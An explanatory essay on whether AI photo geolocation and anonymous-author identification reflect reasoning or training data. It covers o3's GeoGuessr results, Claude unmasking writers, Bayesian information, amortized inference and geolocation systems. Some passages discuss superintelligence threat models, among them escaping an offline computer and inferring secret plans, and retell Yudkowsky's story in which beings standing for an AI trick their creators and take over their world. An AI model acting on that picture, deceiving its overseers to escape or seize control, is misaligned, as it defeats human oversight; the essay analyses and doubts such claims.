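# Whether AI inferences from a single photo or paragraph come from reasoning or from training data

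## What the demonstrations showed and what is disputed

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. The strongest can often name the place where an ordinary outdoor photograph was taken, even with no landmark or street sign in view. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also name the writer of many unpublished paragraphs. In both tasks, the model draws a much larger conclusion from a sparse cue, which is a small piece of evidence such as one photo or one paragraph.

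The first ability drew wide attention in the spring of 2025 and the second a year later. Some people take them as evidence that enough intelligence can make up for missing observation. Others answer that the models trained on vast amounts of what people have written and photographed, so they had already learned most of what they needed before they saw the new photo. The disagreement matters because some arguments about AI risk assume that a very intelligent system could infer decisive facts from very little evidence.

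### Six pictures

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, a photo of a nondescript beach. The model correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Commenters suspected a trick, such as o3 using location data hidden in the file or information from Piper's earlier chats. Scott Alexander tested how far the ability went and described the results in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (May 2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess where a Google Street View image comes from.

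Alexander took some precautions against cheating. He pasted a screenshot of each picture into a paint program and saved it again to strip out the metadata. He also flipped every image left to right to make it harder to match against Street View. Only one picture came from within a thousand miles of where he was, so his internet address could not have helped much. All but the first picture were old personal photos that had never been online.

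That first picture showed a flat, empty plain a few miles west of Amistad, near the border of Texas and New Mexico, and it did come from Street View. o3 answered "Llano Estacado", a region of roughly 300 by 100 miles that contains the spot. When Alexander asked for something more specific, it chose a point about 110 miles from the actual location. This is probably his most striking result and also the weakest evidence of reasoning, since nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that o3 trained on that image or others taken nearby.

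The second picture is harder to dismiss. Alexander had climbed Kala Pattar in Nepal and planted the flag of an imaginary country that he and a dozen or so other people had invented. The photo showed the flag and some rocks, with no vegetation or sky. o3 correctly guessed Nepal, just north-east of the settlement of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km.

o3 then began to make mistakes. It guessed that a photo of a friend's girlfriend's dorm room at Sonoma State University in California was from Ohio State, describing this as a typical campus rather than a precise claim. It did date the room to about 2000–2007, and Alexander had taken the photo around 2005. For a close-up of a lawn in Westland, Michigan, it guessed the Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin. A wider view that included the house behind the lawn should have been easier, but o3 placed it in Richfield, Minnesota, with about 40%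 confidence that it was within 15 km. It gave Michigan and Ontario a combined probability of about 10%. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street and found it uncannily similar to his old street.

The remaining picture, a zoomed-in piece of the Mekong River at Chiang Saen in Thailand, was close to a plain brown rectangle. o3 ranked the Ganges first and the lower Mississippi second, with the Huang He and the Mekong at about 10% each. It wrote that it had marked the Mekong down because upstream dams now trap silt and the lower river has recently shifted from brown towards aquamarine. But the photo was from 2008. When Alexander repeated the test in a new window and gave the year, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it placed the photo near Phnom Penh, hundreds of miles from the correct spot.

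He had used a very long prompt that Piper had built by asking o3 how it could have avoided each mistake. The prompt seems to have contributed nothing to o3's accuracy. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, ran o3 on 200 public images in 2026, with the long prompt and with a short one. The median error was 102 km with the long prompt and 83 km with the short one, and 58 of the 200 guesses made with the short prompt were within 25 km. Goedecke also found that two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, did worse than o3, with median errors around 160 km.

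Six pictures chosen by one person cannot establish a success rate, and o3 is now an old model, but larger tests of current models support Alexander's findings. For *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), the investigative group Bellingcat collected 52 photos that had never appeared on the internet and asked each model for a single set of coordinates. The best models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of the true location, and several placed at least ten within 1 km. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers a test on 6,000 public Flickr photos, without search or other tools. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of the photos within 1 km of the true location. Many of those photos could have been in the training data, but another set from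 after the models' training cutoff gave a similar distribution of results.

At GeoGuessr, o3 performed about as well as an expert human player. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported on a five-round match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a player just below the game's top division, although Patterson's guess was closer in three of the rounds. Newer models look stronger. Anthropic compares its 37 km figure with a median of 151 km for the game's top players, who could also pan and move around the scene. The comparison is loose, because the players saw Street View scenes and the models saw Flickr photos.

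### A paragraph without a byline

Piper had a similar test for writing. Whenever a company released a new model, she pasted in text from her unpublished drafts and asked who wrote it. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of a 125-word passage about the Ukrainian television comedy *Servant of the People*. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

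Piper had switched memory off and used incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and she got it again through the programming interface, which bypasses the chat app. She conceded that the passage was easy in some respects, because it was plainly the start of a political column and she has published a great many of those. She then tried other kinds of writing. Claude named her from a progress report on a school pupil's writing, while ChatGPT guessed Freddie deBoer and Gemini guessed Duncan Sabien. Claude also named her from a film review, a genre in which she had never published; the previous version, Opus 4.6, had named a different writer. With a fantasy novel, Claude needed about 500 words to identify her. Both Claude and ChatGPT named her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, though Piper allows that its subject, competitive debating,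 could have been a clue.

Account details can affect such tests in ways that are easy to overlook. One reader of Piper's article kept getting Alexander and Yglesias as answers, then realised that most of the guesses were on a list of writers in his own saved preferences. After he deleted the list, every run gave Piper. A second reader made a stronger objection, that Piper is known for testing chatbots this way, so a model that has learned this might guess her whenever someone pastes in a draft and asks who wrote it. One of her failed attempts gives this some support, because Claude named Piper as the author of a friend's messages.

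That cannot be the full explanation, because Claude has also identified people who are not known for running this test. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Stevens, a self-described minor internet personality, gave Opus 4.7 a description of a jiu-jitsu move that he had written the day before, on a subject he believes he had hardly ever mentioned online. Claude reliably named him. He mentioned in the prompt that earlier Claude models had succeeded, but the prompt without the jiu-jitsu description was not enough to identify him. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), identifying the columnist Megan McArdle took 1,132 words from the opening of an unpublished science fiction novel. The replication in Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) is much weaker evidence, because Tom Chivers used a passage from a book he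 had published in 2019, which may have been in Claude's training data.

The best evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026), which tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers. The reviews were written for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, and neither they nor their authors' identities had ever been public. Given one review at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, the model named the reviewer for 55% of them.

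*Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused the task far more often and never correctly identified the same blogger. Other people had mixed results with it. Nobody in the discussion could tell whether Anthropic had trained the model to hold back or had weakened the skill by accident, so a failed guess is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

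### How much information a guess needs

Three terms from probability theory are enough to quantify these inferences. A prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing the evidence, including how causes and signs are related. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

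If a photo could come from anywhere on land, with every square kilometre equally likely, picking out the right square kilometre takes about 27 bits, because halving the world's 149 million square km of land 27 times leaves about one. A guess that only has to fall within 25 km takes about 16 bits. A circle of that radius covers π × 25², or about 1,960 square km, and the world's land is about 76,000 times as large (2¹⁶ is 65,536).

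The bits come from clues. Before anyone looks at the photo, the odds that it comes from one particular circle are about 1 to 76,000. Suppose it shows a type of utility pole that is eight times as common in photos from that circle as in photos from elsewhere. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 8 gives 1 to 9,500. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the pole provides three bits. All the clues together need a likelihood ratio of about 76,000 to reach even odds. The ratios for individual clues can simply be multiplied together only if the clues are independent. Dry grass and a pale sky tend to occur together, so the sky adds less evidence once the grass has been counted.

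| Guess | Area (square km) | Bits, if all land is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| The right square kilometre | 1 | 27 |
| Kala Pattar, within 8 km | 200 | 19.5 |
| Any place, within 25 km | 1,960 | 16 |
| "Llano Estacado" | 78,000 | 11 |

But people do not take photos evenly across the land. If, for illustration, half of all photos come from 1% of the land, each square km in that 1% starts out 50 times as probable as it did under the even spread. That provides 5.6 bits before anyone examines the photo. Locating a photo from that 1% to within 25 km then takes about 10.6 bits instead of 16, and finding the right square km takes 21.5. Photos from the other 99% become harder to locate by one bit. A reasoner who knows where people take photos therefore needs less information from the picture itself.

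This makes the Nepal guess a little less surprising. A good share of its almost 20 bits may have come from the prior rather than the rocks, because people who plant flags on bare rock and photograph them are mostly hikers on well-known high routes, and Kala Pattar is a standard stop on the trek to Everest base camp. The same applies to identifying authors. Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, but if only 10,000 people plausibly write American political columns of that sort, the 125 words had to supply only about 13. Even the wrong answers, Yglesias and Alexander, reflected much of that narrowing.

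A model's prior knowledge can also mislead it. Anthropic describes a photo of a pub called the Stags Head, which Claude Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Two weaker models got stuck on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. One ultimately placed the photo in Wellington and the other in Melbourne.

The river example shows a likelihood ratio changing. The image was the same both times, but the year 2008 changed how probable brown water was if the river was the Mekong, because o3 already had information linking dams, silt and colour. The number of bits needed to reach an answer can be calculated, but a reasoner can gain them only if it knows the likelihood ratios, such as which poles stand where, what dams do to a river, and how often Piper writes a certain kind of sentence. The dispute starts with where the model got those ratios.

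### Work done before the question, and work done after

Computer scientists use the term amortized inference for answering with a mapping learned in advance from many earlier cases, so that a new case takes little work. Artillery firing tables applied the same idea. A gunner under fire had no time to work out the path of a shell, so before electronic computers, armies paid people to do the calculations in advance for many distances, and the gunner looked up the angle. A neural network that goes straight from an image to a place name does something similar. The opposite is test-time reasoning, which is computation done after the question arrives, such as step-by-step thinking, calculation or search.

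*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) illustrates test-time reasoning with a photo of an ordinary house and some hills near Willison's home in El Granada, California. o3 worked on it for nearly seven minutes, writing code to crop and enlarge parts of the image 25 times, examining a licence plate, and comparing what it saw with what it had noted before. Its first answer was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its second was El Granada. Willison later found that o3 had access to his rough location, but it also gave convincing answers for photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires. It is unclear whether the seven minutes of work produced the answer. Willison found the 25 crops "a little performative", and Piper thought the reasons models gave for naming her were made up afterwards.

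Amortized inference is more than memorising, and much of the dispute over the claim that "it was in the training data" comes from treating the two as the same. A gunner whose firing table lists angles for 4,300 and 4,400 metres can estimate the angle for a target at 4,350 metres by choosing one in between. That distance is a new item, which for an AI model means a case that is absent from the training data but follows regularities present in it. Examples include an unpublished photo of a familiar kind of landscape and an unpublished paragraph by someone who has published a million words.

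If the same gunner fires a shell with a new shape and different drag, every row of the table is wrong, and interpolating between rows does not help. The shell represents a new regularity, meaning a link between signs and causes that the training data neither states nor illustrates. The gunner might still cope by working out a new table from physics. That would be serious test-time reasoning, and it would depend on knowing laws general enough to cover the new shell.

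Alexander's private photos, Bellingcat's 52, Piper's drafts and the ICML reviews were all new, which rules out the simplest explanation based on training data, that the model had seen the same photo or paragraph with its label attached. They do not show a model finding a new pattern. The Mekong case comes closest, because o3 had to combine a date with a fact about dams, but people had already written that fact down.

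### Why the difference matters

Alexander related the photos to an older debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Some writers expect such a system to do things that look like magic, such as escaping from a computer with no network connection or building nanomachines out of simple parts. Sceptics reply that intelligence does not make impossible things possible. Alexander felt that watching o3 play gave him his first real evidence on the question, and he compared himself to a chimp looking at a helicopter.

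Much depends on how far that evidence can be generalized. The worrying argument can be reconstructed in steps. A model can work out where a photo was taken even when most people see no clues in it. The photo therefore contained the information, and people lacked the skill to read it. More capable systems will have more of that skill, so a sufficiently capable one could infer a strategic fact from a few public traces. A strategic fact is one that changes who would prevail in a conflict or competition, such as a rival's secret plan or an undisclosed weakness. If this argument is right, secrecy protects much less than people suppose.

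The argument is weakest where it moves from locating photos to inferring secret plans. A model can learn from millions of photos with known locations, but nobody has a comparable collection of secret plans, each labelled with the traces it left behind. If the photo guesses depend on that kind of training data, they are weak evidence of what a model can infer without it.

There are three main views of how the models make these inferences. The first is that the answer comes from training. The model has already seen the relevant patterns in more cases than any person could, so it does little more than look the answer up. One commenter under *Claude doesn't know who you are* attributed the skill at inferring things about authors to "having read most of the text on the internet". The second is that a better reasoner gets more from the same evidence. It notices cues and weighs hypotheses that a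 weaker one would miss, so it needs less observation to reach the same conclusion. The third is that training and thinking can replace each other, at least within limits, so a model that learned less in training can partly make up for it by computing longer when asked.

All three explanations predict that a strong model will do well on a photo of a beach in California. They make different predictions for cases where the same model gets more time to think, where there is little training data on the place or writer, and where the regularity is missing.

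## The view that training supplies the answer

In a comment reprinted in Alexander (2025), *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, the computer scientist Daniel Kang argued that o3's guesses about where photos were taken "shouldn't update you very much". He thought o3 had probably trained on a lot of GeoGuessr-style tasks, because location guesses are easy to check and he assumed that OpenAI was training its reasoning models on every checkable task it could think of. He also argued that people have known since about 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, that a specialized system with enough data can easily beat humans.

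This is part of a larger argument. No single author sets all of it out, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. A cue helps to locate a photo only if the reasoner knows how common that cue is in one place compared with others.
2. Nobody can get that knowledge by thinking harder about the cue. Somebody has to look at many places and record what is there.
3. Models got the knowledge in training, from far more places than any person visits.
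4. A trained model therefore has little left to work out when a new photo arrives.
5. So a correct guess from one photo depends on millions of earlier observations. Training moved the observing to an earlier date, and intelligence did not replace it.

Several people have defended parts of this view. Hays wrote in *Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision* (2009) that locating photos depends heavily on visual memory, and that someone who does not know a region's buildings and plants will struggle to narrow down where a photo was taken. Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin wrote in *PlaNet* (2016) that their program's wins over well-travelled people came from having seen "many more places than any human can ever visit". Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), described almost all of current machine learning as answering with a function that training has already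 fitted. None of them concludes that intelligence cannot replace observation, though Kang comes close. The claim that thinking cannot supply the missing knowledge seems to have no named defender, and it is the weakest of the five claims.

### One search per photo, or one function for all photos

The firing table was an informal picture of amortized inference. The formal version is easiest to understand next to its opposite, direct inference. Let x be a photo and z the unknown place. The ideal answer is the posterior, p(z | x), which is the probability of each place given the photo. Computing it exactly is usually too expensive, so direct inference looks for a good approximation. It takes a family of simpler distributions q(z; ψ), where ψ stands for some adjustable numbers, and searches for the setting that fits best:

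ψ̂(x) = argmin over ψ of KL( q(z; ψ) ‖ p(z | x) )

"Argmin" means the value that makes the expression smallest. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly q matches the posterior, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Each photo has its own posterior, so each needs its own search.

Weyand and colleagues describe an earlier system that extracted the skyline from a city photo and matched it against a 3D model of that city. Such a system needs no labelled photo from the same spot, but it must repeat the matching for every photo.

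Amortized inference does one big search in advance. It takes a dataset D of photos paired with their correct places, and fits a single function f with parameters φ:

φ̂ = argmin over φ of the average, across all pairs (x, z) in D, of L( z, f(x; φ) )

L is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. After fitting, the answer for a new photo is f(x; φ̂), which takes one evaluation of the function and no search.

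Millidge draws the same contrast, but readers found mistakes in the notation, which the formulas above correct. One version of the post maximized a loss that it should have minimized. The formula for direct inference compared q with the joint probability p(x, z) where a reader expected the posterior. This doesn't change which ψ is best, because the two versions differ only by log p(x), which does not depend on ψ. The amortized formula also used one symbol for both the parameters of the fitted function and the answers in the dataset, which makes it hard to see what training adjusts.

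The idea predates its use in arguments about AI safety. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) gave algorithms that do a lot of computing upfront so that a program can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) applied the idea to people, who may reuse earlier inferences where a textbook reasoner would start afresh. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports that amortized methods can solve some problems many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary methods, by exploiting the structure that similar problems share.

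The shared structure also limits amortized reasoners. More computing time in training brings an amortized reasoner closer to the best possible summary of its dataset, which may not contain the right answer, whereas more computing time brings a direct reasoner closer to the right answer for the case in front of it. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. The internet contains only people's guesses about what such a book would say, so a model that imitates the internet more accurately gets better at producing guesses.

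An amortized reasoner's mistakes should therefore depend on what it practised on, and people's mistakes do seem to. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) studied two well-known errors in human probability judgments: giving too little weight to new evidence and too little to the prior. They could systematically control both errors by changing the mix of questions that participants saw.

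### Locating photos without a word of reasoning

If the argument is right, a program that cannot reason in words should still be able to tell where a photo was taken after training on enough photos. Researchers built several such programs long before o3.

Hays and Efros (2008), in *IM2GPS*, made the first program that could locate general photos from anywhere in the world. They downloaded 6,472,304 pictures from Flickr, keeping only those with both GPS coordinates and a place-name tag, because pictures tagged with a place name are less likely to show something unrelated to the place, such as a pet. The program reduced each picture to several sets of numbers describing its colours, its textures, the angles and lengths of its straight lines, and its rough layout. It computed the same numbers for a new photo, compared them with those of every stored photo, and returned the coordinates of the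 closest match. A variant took the 120 closest matches, grouped them by location and chose the biggest group.

The program im2gps placed 16% of 237 test photos within 200 km of their true location, compared with about 1% for random guessing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the work, it did this without scanning the photos for clues a person might use, such as clothing, plants or the language on street signs. Only about 5% of the test photos showed a recognizable tourist site, and the database contained no other photos by the same photographers.

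Hays then reran the test with smaller databases. With 90 photos to match against, im2gps did no better than chance. With the full collection it did 16 times better than chance, and accuracy doubled between about 600,000 photos and six million. This is the cleanest evidence for the view that training supplies the answer, because only the number of photos changed. The program also did badly where it had little to match against. On a second test set, spread evenly over 955 regions of the globe, it placed only 2.3% of photos within 200 km of the right location. Chance was also much lower there, at 0.13%, so im2gps still beat it by a similar factor.

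im2gps amortized very little, since it kept its photos and went through all of them for every query. PlaNet, from 2016, is amortized inference in the full sense. Weyand and colleagues collected 126 million photos with recorded coordinates from all over the web and trained on 91 million of them. They cut the map into cells, splitting any cell that held more than 10,000 photos and discarding any with fewer than 50, which left 26,263. A neural network then learned to take the pixels of a photo and give a probability for each cell.

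The camera or phone recorded the location of most of PlaNet's 91 million training photos, and nobody inferred the location of any of them. PlaNet's training data therefore consisted of observations, as the argument requires, unlike firing tables, which stored the results of people's calculations.

Fitting the function took two and a half months on 200 processor cores. If PlaNet then located a million photos, that would be about 22 minutes of one core's time per photo. For a billion photos, it would be 1.3 seconds. The technique takes its name from accounting, where amortizing means spreading a fixed cost over many uses.

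PlaNet's finished network takes up 377 megabytes, while im2gps, at 100,000 bytes per photo, would need about nine terabytes to hold the same training set (the PlaNet paper prints 8.5 gigabytes, which must be a slip). PlaNet has roughly four bytes for each photo it trained on, far too few to keep the pictures, so training could only keep what many of them had in common. Such a model "looks up" the answer only in a loose sense.

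Weyand's group also tested which parts of a picture mattered by covering them one at a time with a grey box. For a photo from Norway, hiding the snowy mountains lowered PlaNet's confidence in the right answer the most, while the house in front was fairly generic. For a photo from Shanghai, hiding the palm trees raised its confidence in the right answer, because palms are uncommon there and so have a likelihood ratio below one. PlaNet had learned this from pixels and coordinates alone.

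PlaNet then played 50 rounds of GeoGuessr against ten well-travelled people, who had to guess from a single fixed view. It won 28 rounds, with a median error of 1,132 km against 2,321 km for the humans, even though the humans could read street signs and some knew that Street View does not cover China. Weyand's group attributed the result to the number of places in PlaNet's training photos. No traveller has seen so many different places with the coordinates attached, although every adult has seen more images overall. Looking at 91 million photos, at one a second for 16 hours a day, would take a little over four years.

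By 2023 a system of this kind could beat a professional. The system in *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) started as CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained on 400 million captioned images. The researchers trained it further on 400,000 Street View images from 100,000 locations, with captions they generated from templates, such as one saying that people in this location drive on the left. PIGEON turns a scene into a list of numbers, uses them to give each map cell a probability, and compares the scene with the training locations in the five most probable cells. Its answer is always one of those locations.

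One improvement was in how the training scored wrong answers. Earlier systems treated all wrong cells as equally wrong, so a guess just across the border cost as much as one on another continent. PIGEON gives partial credit. A cell receives the weight

exp( −(d − d₀) / 75 )

where d is the distance in kilometres from the photo to the centre of that cell, and d₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away than the correct one gets a weight of 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets 0.02. In the simplest version of the system, this change cut the average error from 990 km to 877 km.

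PIGEON located photos without writing down any reasons. Haas and colleagues tested it on 5,000 locations they had held back from training, and it named the right country 92% of the time and came within 25 km for 40.4% of them. It had four pictures of each location, covering the full circle, which helped a great deal. In blind matches, it outperformed players in GeoGuessr's top division, the best 0.01%, and won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals.

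The general-purpose models are harder to classify because o3 writes at length before it answers, but models that don't do this can also locate photos. Alexander pointed to DeepGuessr, a benchmark on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models without extended thinking, did almost as well as the reasoning models. GPT-4.5 also lacks extended thinking, and a report that Gwern lists in *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* calls photo location its "one shockingly impressive capability". The gap between the two kinds of model was wider on the GeoGuessr scenes that Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) used for *GeoRC*. GPT-4.1 named the right country 77.8% of the time and the reasoning model GPT-5 did so 88.4% of the time, although the two models differ in more than how long they think.

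The DeepGuessr scores also count against Kang's specific guess about o3. As Alexander noted, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably had too little specialized training for it to have included GeoGuessr. If they are nearly as good as o3, most of the skill came from general training on pictures and text. The larger argument about training would still hold, but the model would not have needed training on this specific task.

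### What the experts have memorized

Human experts get their skill in a similar way, and say so. Willison quotes Sam Patterson, the player who narrowly lost to o3, on a flashcard deck "with hundreds of entries" for road lines, power poles, bollards, architecture and licence plates. Patterson also knows that Google has used several generations of camera, but only one or two in most countries, so picture quality alone can reveal the country. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joins the images left large rifts in the sky. In Nigeria and Tunisia, a second car follows the camera car.

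These facts are good evidence that someone has to have looked. A person could know everything about the history, climate and economy of Senegal and never deduce a rift in the sky. The same is true of much road paint. One of the champion players who wrote explanations for Talreja and colleagues recognized Panama from the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge. Across 800 such explanations, the players cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. The reigning world champion, Radu Casapu, still beat the best model tested, getting 97.3% of countries right against the model's 91.2%.

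Ordinary people seem to rely on memory too. Hays asked 20 people to locate 64 photos on a globe. They could study half of the photos for as long as they liked, and saw the other half for a tenth of a second, which is too short to move the eyes to a detail. Unlimited time helped surprisingly little, and the difference was not statistically significant when guesses within 400 km counted as correct. Hays took this to suggest that people "either knew it or they didn't". But participants spent only about seven seconds longer on the photos they could study, so the experiment did not test how much hard thinking can help. Extra time did help with some photos, such as one of the Tokyo subway. People who saw it briefly confused it with other big cities, while those who had time to notice the writing all guessed somewhere in Asia.

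Psychologists found something similar in chess decades earlier. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could replace about 16 pieces and a beginner about four, but the master's advantage disappeared when the experimenters scattered the pieces at random. The advantage evidently came from experience rather than better general memory. Masters had seen so many games that they could recognize familiar groups of pieces at a glance, and random boards contain few such groups. An amortized reasoner should lose its advantage in the same way when a case stops following the regularities it learned from.

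François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, builds this distinction between skill and intelligence into a definition. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what is built in before it learns anything), its experience and how hard it is to generalize. On this definition, a high GeoGuessr score is no evidence of intelligence until one knows how much built-in knowledge and experience it took. Patterson got close to the top division with a few hundred flashcards, a lot of practice and the experience of an ordinary life, whereas PIGEON needed 400,000 Street View images on top of CLIP's 400 million.

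Chollet's definition is useful but awkward to apply to a model like o3. It measures efficiency over a range of tasks, and o3's range is very wide. The same training that taught o3 geography also taught it to program, translate and give passable tax advice, so it would be unfair to count all of it as training for geography.

### How far the argument goes

The argument is right that someone had to observe the bollards, but it is weaker for cues in general, because some of them follow from laws. At solar noon on an equinox, a one-metre post on level ground casts a one-metre shadow at 45 degrees of latitude. Someone who knows the geometry can work out the latitude from the shadow without having seen a photo labelled with its location. The geometry also rests on observation, but a few facts cover every post on Earth. Millidge makes the same point about chess, where a search program needs only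 the rules and a great deal of computing, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games. So reasoning can replace examples when a few known rules determine the answer, but there are no such rules for road paint.

What a model learns from its training data can also be broad. Haas and colleagues trained a second system, PIGEOTTO, on about 4.5 million photos from Flickr and Wikipedia, with no Street View images. They tested it on a set of Street View images, 92% of them from spots more than 100 metres from any photo in the Flickr collection. PIGEOTTO placed 65.7% within 750 km, roughly the right country. The previous best system, which had trained on the same Flickr collection, placed 26.9% within that distance.

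A hundred metres is a lenient standard for an unseen place, since a training photo from the next street could still reveal the location. But if PIGEOTTO had relied on nearby photos, its good guesses should have been very accurate, and it placed only 9.2% of photos within 25 km and 0.7% within 1 km. Apparently it could identify what part of the world a road was in without training photos of that road or its neighbours. These were new items in the sense used earlier, and PIGEOTTO applied regularities it had learned from a different kind of photo.

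Another difficulty for the view is that the amount of observation does not explain the amount of skill. Four systems have taken the same test, the 237 photos that Hays and Efros put together:

| System | Photos with coordinates | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| im2gps, original | 6.5 million | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| im2gps, improved | 6.5 million | 21.9% | 32.1% | 35.4% |
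| PlaNet | 91 million | 24.5% | 37.6% | 53.6% |
| PIGEOTTO | 4.5 million | 40.9% | 63.3% | 82.3% |

PIGEOTTO did far better than PlaNet despite being trained on a twentieth as many labelled photos, partly because it started from CLIP. The captions of CLIP's 400 million training images must have included a great many place names. This gave PIGEOTTO more observations, though less direct ones, so the comparison is not decisive.

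Comparing the two versions of im2gps is a fairer test because both used a database of the same size. Accuracy within 200 km roughly doubled in the newer version because it described pictures better and had a better method of choosing among the matches. Hays remarked of an earlier round of these improvements that the program's memory had stayed the same size while its ability to "understand" scenes had changed. Both versions needed the database, but about half of the newer version's correct answers depended on the improved methods.

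The fourth step of the argument, that a trained model has little left to work out, is also open to challenge. Fitting a function to examples determines what it should output, but not how it computes that output. Millidge allows that the best way to fit some datasets may be to learn a procedure that solves each case, so that training an amortized system produces a direct one inside it. Millidge thought this would be hard for current networks, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers and search needs repetition. One reader replied that nobody knows what kind of network a search requires. Another pointed out that a language model does repeat its computation, since every word it writes becomes part of its next input, and Millidge also describes step-by-step writing as a basic form of direct optimization. A model could therefore get all its knowledge from training and still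 have to work out an answer for each new photo, using a procedure it learned in training.

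## The view that greater intelligence draws more from the same evidence

If a model has to work out part of its answer for each new photo, a better reasoner might get more from the same photo. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, made the best-known argument for this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. He thinks people extract only a tiny part of the information in what they see, so a far better reasoner could learn far more from the same observations.

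### A message in the stars

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, about once a second, a star starts becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, with timing that lines up only for observers on Earth. People record the changes as ones and zeros. They notice that the digits fall into groups of 32 and that the sequence nearly repeats after 512 groups, as the rows of a picture would. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, they have a grid of 512 by 256 cells of 32 bits each, or 4,194,304 bits.

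The second grid arrives ten years later. By then some physicists have guessed that the first one shows objects in a five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat surface, and the second fits small movements of those objects. The third shows how the movements speed up or slow down, which forces a major revision of the equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. Eventually people work out how the aliens think, trick them into giving humans access to their network, and build machines in the aliens' world. The period from the first conversation to the end lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

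The humans in the story stand for an AI, the aliens for the people who built it, and each grid for one frame of video. Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, an ideal reasoner connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might rank the theory below Newton's, but the theory would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

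The story is not evidence, since Yudkowsky decided what the physicists would find. They also start with centuries of mathematics and physics from their own world. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians would have invented projections and calculus even if they had never seen an accelerating billiard ball. That is plausible, but a reasoner that knows all the mathematics still has to find out which part describes its world.

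### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky measures the waste against Solomonoff induction, an ideal that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It uses Bayes's rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the utility pole example. The rule does not supply the starting odds, so Solomonoff added a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computer program that generates the observations, and a program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

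Suppose law A takes 100 bits to write down and law B takes 120. A starts out 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as B. B becomes more probable than A only if it assigns the observations more than 2²⁰ times the probability that A assigns them. If both laws predict the observations equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and A remains 2²⁰ times as probable no matter how much data of that kind comes in.

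The ideal reasoner does this for all possible programs at once. It gives a string of observations x the total weight

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs whose output begins with x

and predicts the next bit by comparing the total for x followed by 1 with the total for x followed by 0.

Yudkowsky agrees with the people who often tell him that there must be a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data, but he thinks the limit is much higher than they imagine. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is finite but far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones, and an alien grid has four million bits.

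*That Alien Message* also includes two qualifications that are important to the apple example. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a later critique, illustrates the second point with someone who says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No superintelligence could work out the third sibling's sex from that statement, because the information is not in it.

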